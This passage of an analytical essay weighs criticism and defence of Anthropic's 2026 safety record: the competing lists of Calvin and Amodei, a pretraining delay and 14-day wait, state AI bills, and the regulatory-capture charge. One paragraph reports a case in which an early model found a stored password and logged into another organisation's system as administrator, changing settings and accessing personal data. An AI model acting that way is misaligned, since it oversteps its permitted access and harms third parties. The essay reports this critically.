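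That episode is also Anthropic's best excuse. The company had spent the year fighting a government that labelled it a supply-chain risk and then forced its best models offline for 18 days. Bullock accepted that someone who takes safety seriously might still want to limit emergency powers if they didn't trust the president to use them fairly. But that distrust doesn't explain why the draft also took powers away from the states.

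### Calvin's list

On October 19, Calvin wrote that Anthropic still wasn't engaging with the main issue. He listed nine things that he thought were more consistent with a company trying to win the race to superintelligence than with one trying to slow it down. The examples come from *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz's account of the exchange.

| Calvin's example | What it bears on |
|---|---|
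| Anthropic set up a team to design its own chips | Harmful effect (faster development) |
| It made deals for $500 billion of computing power | Harmful effect (faster development) |
| Claude now "leads" 26 percent of its AI development tasks | Harmful effect (faster development) |
| It spends massive computing power on speeding up AI research | Harmful effect (faster development) |
| It dropped its commitment to pause | Broken promise |
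| It wrote a weaker framework for California, with nothing binding on internal use | Harmful effect (weaker legal duties) |
| It told Congress that misconfiguration best explained Claude's hacking incidents | Harmful effect (misinformed lawmakers) |
| It commented that "you can't do safety from second place" | Evidence of motive |
| It circulated the draft bill | Harmful effect, and a conflict with its June condition |

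Only the commitment to pause could plausibly be called a broken promise. The first four examples are ways of staying at the frontier, which Anthropic has always said it intends to do, so only someone who thinks its presence there does more harm than good would object to them.

The letter to Congress is harder to classify. Anthropic later walked it back, and its share prospectus, the S-1, describes incidents of the same kind in more detail. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that an error had left a test environment connected to the internet. An early version of one model kept working on an impossible task and came across a stored password. It used the password to log in to another organisation's system as an administrator, change settings and access someone's personal data. The misconfiguration explains how the model got out but not why it kept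 going, and legislators needed to know about both.

### Amodei's list

Amodei replied on October 21. He thanked Calvin for his scrutiny and said a company of Anthropic's size should face harsh criticism practically every day. But he thought his list of safety decisions from the past year that required sacrifices would "far outweigh" Calvin's. Each item on his list is evidence of caution only if a lab interested solely in winning would probably have refused to do it.

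| Amodei's example | What it cost Anthropic | Strength as a signal |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting SB 53 and other state laws | Goodwill in Washington | Moderate |
| Strict biological safeguards | Customers with harmless requests | Strong |
| Delaying the general release of Mythos | Sales and part of its lead | Strong, though the size is disputed |
| Publishing *Policy on the AI Exponential* | Very little | Weak |
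| Refusing the Pentagon's terms | A contract, and the risk of a blacklisting | Strong |
| Supporting export controls | Some goodwill | Weak, because they also hinder rivals |
| Refusing to sell to Chinese-controlled companies | Revenue | Moderate |
| Publishing long risk reports and system cards | Staff time and some embarrassment | Moderate |
| Giving 5 percent of its stock to a public benefit fund | Perhaps $50 billion | Expensive, but not closely related to model safety |

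The biological safeguards, for example, are a signal that also has a direct effect. According to Constantin, Amodei said that biologists joked about how strict they were, and that rivals sometimes used that strictness to win customers. A lab that cared only about sales would still block obvious requests for weapons to avoid lawsuits, but it would be much less willing to annoy paying scientists.

The gift of stock would be worth about $50 billion at the $1 trillion valuation that Anthropic was seeking, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. It is probably the largest item by dollar value, but it is better evidence of generosity than of caution, because a company could give away that much and still release a dangerous model.

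Anthropic's support for export controls is a weak signal of its intentions because the controls make it harder for Chinese labs to compete with it. But Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI has stopped supporting them, so supporting them evidently isn't in every American lab's interest. He also thinks other considerations left Anthropic little choice in several of these decisions, including in ways the public can't see. If so, those decisions reveal less about the company's intentions.

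### Can nine good acts answer nine bad ones?

Amodei's reply is a reasonable answer to whether Anthropic has done more good than harm, but a weaker answer to Calvin's question about what the company does when safety conflicts with winning. If a company has repeatedly chosen winning in such conflicts, the good it does elsewhere doesn't show that it will choose safety next time.

The two lists are easier to reconcile when sorted by what Anthropic would have had to give up. It has often given up money, by turning away customers and refusing the Pentagon's terms, and at least once, with Mythos, it gave up part of its lead. It has been much less willing to let others decide when it must stop. It dropped a rule that could have forced it to pause, left binding limits on internal use out of its legal framework for California, and drafted a bill that made court orders difficult to get. The journalist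 Kelsey Piper, judging from the bill alone, similarly concluded that Anthropic was terrified of giving the executive branch a flexible power to stop it.

Anthropic supported SB 53, which imposes legal duties on it, and invited evaluators into its offices. But neither step gives an outsider the power to stop a training run.

Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled Calvin's last three examples better, but Mowshowitz took him to be arguing that a company making many fast decisions shouldn't aim for zero mistakes. That is true, but it is a weaker defence here because all three mistakes were convenient for Anthropic. If honest mistakes were equally likely to help or hurt the company, all three would help it one time in eight. Even that overstates the evidence against Anthropic, because Calvin chose which mistakes to list. Anthropic has also made mistakes that hurt its own business, such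 as blocking harmless biology questions after it released Fable.

Amodei defended the change to the scaling policy and the separate California framework as necessary for flexibility. None of his nine examples is relevant to the broken promise, since refusing a military contract doesn't compensate someone who took a job because Anthropic had said it would pause.

According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), Calvin also argued that if OpenAI had done these nine things, Anthropic's employees would have treated them as proof that it cared more about winning than about safety. He is probably right about some of them. Calvin's side should in turn ask how much credit it would have given OpenAI for turning down the Pentagon or holding back its best model for months.

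### The November delay and the 14-day wait

In his second essay, published on November 30, Amodei committed Anthropic to two delays. The company would start pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next frontier model in January instead of November, at least six weeks late. After training any model that advances the frontier, it would also wait 14 days before using that model for research on making later models more capable. Safety and security research would be exempt.

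Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work, including some senior technical leaders. It had set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

The 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to require of every frontier lab. The two are consistent if a lab can sustain the longer wait only when its rivals have to wait too. But the 14-day wait slows research very little, because staff can keep using the previous model. Suppose a new model makes research 10 percent faster than the old one (an invented figure). Fourteen days of work with the old model would have taken 12.7 days with the new one, so the wait delays Anthropic's research by about 1.3 days per model.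 A 90-day wait would delay it by about 8 days.

Most of the benefit would therefore have to come from what Anthropic does during the wait. Two weeks could be valuable if staff find a serious fault in a model before it helps to build its successor, but the rule achieves almost nothing if they find nothing because two weeks is too short for the tests. Amodei calls the wait an experiment, and Anthropic could make it a more useful one by reporting the test results each time.

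Amodei also changed his position on preemption, or at least stated a different one from the draft bill. He wrote that a federal law should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas, and that complying with it shouldn't protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz strongly agreed with both points. The October criticism may have contributed to the change, since Cimino had promised changes to the preemption language within days. However, Tech Trenches notes that Amodei named no bill text, sponsor or committee for his proposed speed limit, and gives more weight to the draft written for congressional staff than to his public essay. Anthropic could answer this criticism by publishing a revised draft.

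### What outsiders can verify about the delay

The best outside evidence for the delay is in the S-1 that Anthropic filed publicly on October 26. In the risk section, the company said it had recently delayed pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month" to protect its weights from theft. Tech Trenches thinks this is the delay Amodei announced five weeks later, and still believes that Anthropic postponed something, because false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk.

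Outsiders know much less about the rest:

- **The original date.** Only Anthropic's own documents show that it had planned to start in November.
- **The reason.** The S-1 mentions protection against theft, while Amodei also mentions alignment. An outsider can't rule out that chips or data weren't ready either.
- **The end of the delay.** Anthropic decides when its safeguards are good enough to start.
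- **The 14-day wait.** Tech Trenches found nothing in the essay about anyone logging which research used a new model, and Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety research.

Embedded evaluators could check most of this if Anthropic let them. They could compare the old training schedule with the new one, confirm that the computing clusters were ready in November, and inspect the records of which jobs used a new model during its first 14 days. They could publish a yes or no on each point without revealing how the company trains its models.

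The stock market is a poor guide to what the delay cost. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, which hardly suggests that investors expected a large loss. But MSCI was adding the shares to its indexes that day, so index funds had to buy them, and nobody can tell how much of the rise came from the essay.

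The S-1 also lets readers compare what Anthropic tells investors with what it tells the public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz takes it to mean that everything in the pacing plan beyond the evaluators has to apply to the whole industry. He also thinks Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. In November, Amodei asked for a legal speed limit on the same process.

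A company can sincerely want a law limiting how fast every lab develops AI and still move fast until one passes. The prospectus shows how much Anthropic would give up under such a law, which makes its request more credible if it lobbies hard for the limit and more suspicious if the limit never appears in a bill. Anthropic also can't easily blame its shareholders for a future decision to race, because its founders collectively control a special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary matters.

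### OpenAI and Anthropic on three state bills

OpenAI's lobbying record is easier to summarise because it has mostly opposed strict state rules or stayed neutral.

| Bill | What it would do | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, 2024) | Require safety plans and let the state sue over catastrophic harm | Asked for changes, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Opposed it |
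| SB 53 (California, 2025) | Require published frameworks and incident reports | Endorsed it | Didn't endorse it, and asked the state to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements |
| SB 3444 (Illinois, 2026) | Shield developers from liability for catastrophes if they published safety reports and didn't act intentionally or recklessly | Opposed it | Supported it |

California's governor vetoed SB 1047, while SB 53 became law. Anthropic objected to SB 1047 letting the state sue before any harm had occurred, and legislators weakened that part before Amodei gave the bill his qualified approval. The objection resembles the high bar for blocking models in Anthropic's 2026 draft. So Anthropic has been reluctant to let governments act early for at least two years, and its trouble with the Trump administration can't fully explain that reluctance.

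Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025. It would have preferred federal rules but said that powerful AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump’s big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that the company had angered White House officials earlier that year by lobbying Congress against a bill to stop states from regulating AI. That lobbying makes the preemption in Anthropic's own 2026 draft look worse, though the draft, unlike the 2025 bill, offered federal safety rules in return.

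OpenAI opposed SB 1047 partly because it thought the federal government should regulate frontier AI. This is consistent with Sam Altman's 2023 Senate testimony, in which he proposed a federal agency to license powerful models. OpenAI's support for SB 3444, another state bill about catastrophic risks, is less consistent with that position. OpenAI could say that it accepts state laws that would match a future national standard. But it opposed the bill that would have increased its responsibility for catastrophes and supported the one that would have reduced it, so critics can fairly say it applied the principle selectively.

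The difference between Anthropic and OpenAI on SB 3444 matters more than the difference between their essays. The bill might prevent someone whose family died in an AI-enabled attack from suing a developer that had merely been careless, which would also give developers less reason to be careful. In November Amodei argued for the opposite rule, that labs should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. On liability, Anthropic's lobbying has been better than OpenAI's, even after the leaked bill.

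Calvin has criticised both OpenAI and Anthropic, and he seems unlikely to go easy on OpenAI. In 2025, during its legal fight with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed him for documents about SB 53, a bill he had worked on. OpenAI said it wanted to know who was funding its critics.

### The charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing *regulatory capture*, which means shaping rules to benefit a company or industry instead of the public. He said Anthropic was using its warnings to frighten people and get regulations that would hurt startups.

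The companies he worries about most would be exempt, because Anthropic's framework would put no new duties on a startup that earns less than $500 million a year from AI and spends less than $1 billion on AI research. The charge has more force for a company just above those limits, since a rule that treats every company alike can still protect the biggest ones. If complying cost $50 million a year, that would be 10 percent of a $500 million revenue, but less than 0.1 percent of Anthropic's annual revenue if every quarter matched the $16.8 billion of its third.

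Sacks and Calvin both suspect Anthropic of self-interest, but they expect it to want opposite things. If Anthropic wanted to burden smaller rivals, it should favour expensive rules, strict licences and a powerful regulator. But its draft bill had no licensing for auditors and gave the government hardly any power to write new rules. The bill therefore looks more like an attempt to protect Anthropic from the government than from competitors.

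Mother Jones reports that Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. The increase shows that Anthropic wants influence, but a company sincerely trying to get a safety law passed would also need lobbyists.

Sacks made a related charge in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Sacks suggested that an existing network of advocates had spread Coxon's message. Amuse on X's *Follow the Power*, a newsletter that supports Sacks, adds that Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round and is associated with a fund that recommended $516,000 for Encode in 2025. It says Calvin was among the first to share Coxon's post, but concedes that no document shows Tallinn directing anyone to share it.

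Shared funding is a good reason to ask whether a group is independent. There is some evidence of independence here, because six weeks later Calvin led the public criticism of the company he was supposedly helping. Tallinn's money may explain why several safety groups hold similar views, but it doesn't show that Anthropic controls them.

Even a proven motive wouldn't settle whether a law is good. Mandatory testing might profit Anthropic and still stop a dangerous model. Anyone who dismisses Anthropic's proposals because they serve its interests should apply the same rule to OpenAI's support for SB 3444, and to investors who would gain from having no regulation.
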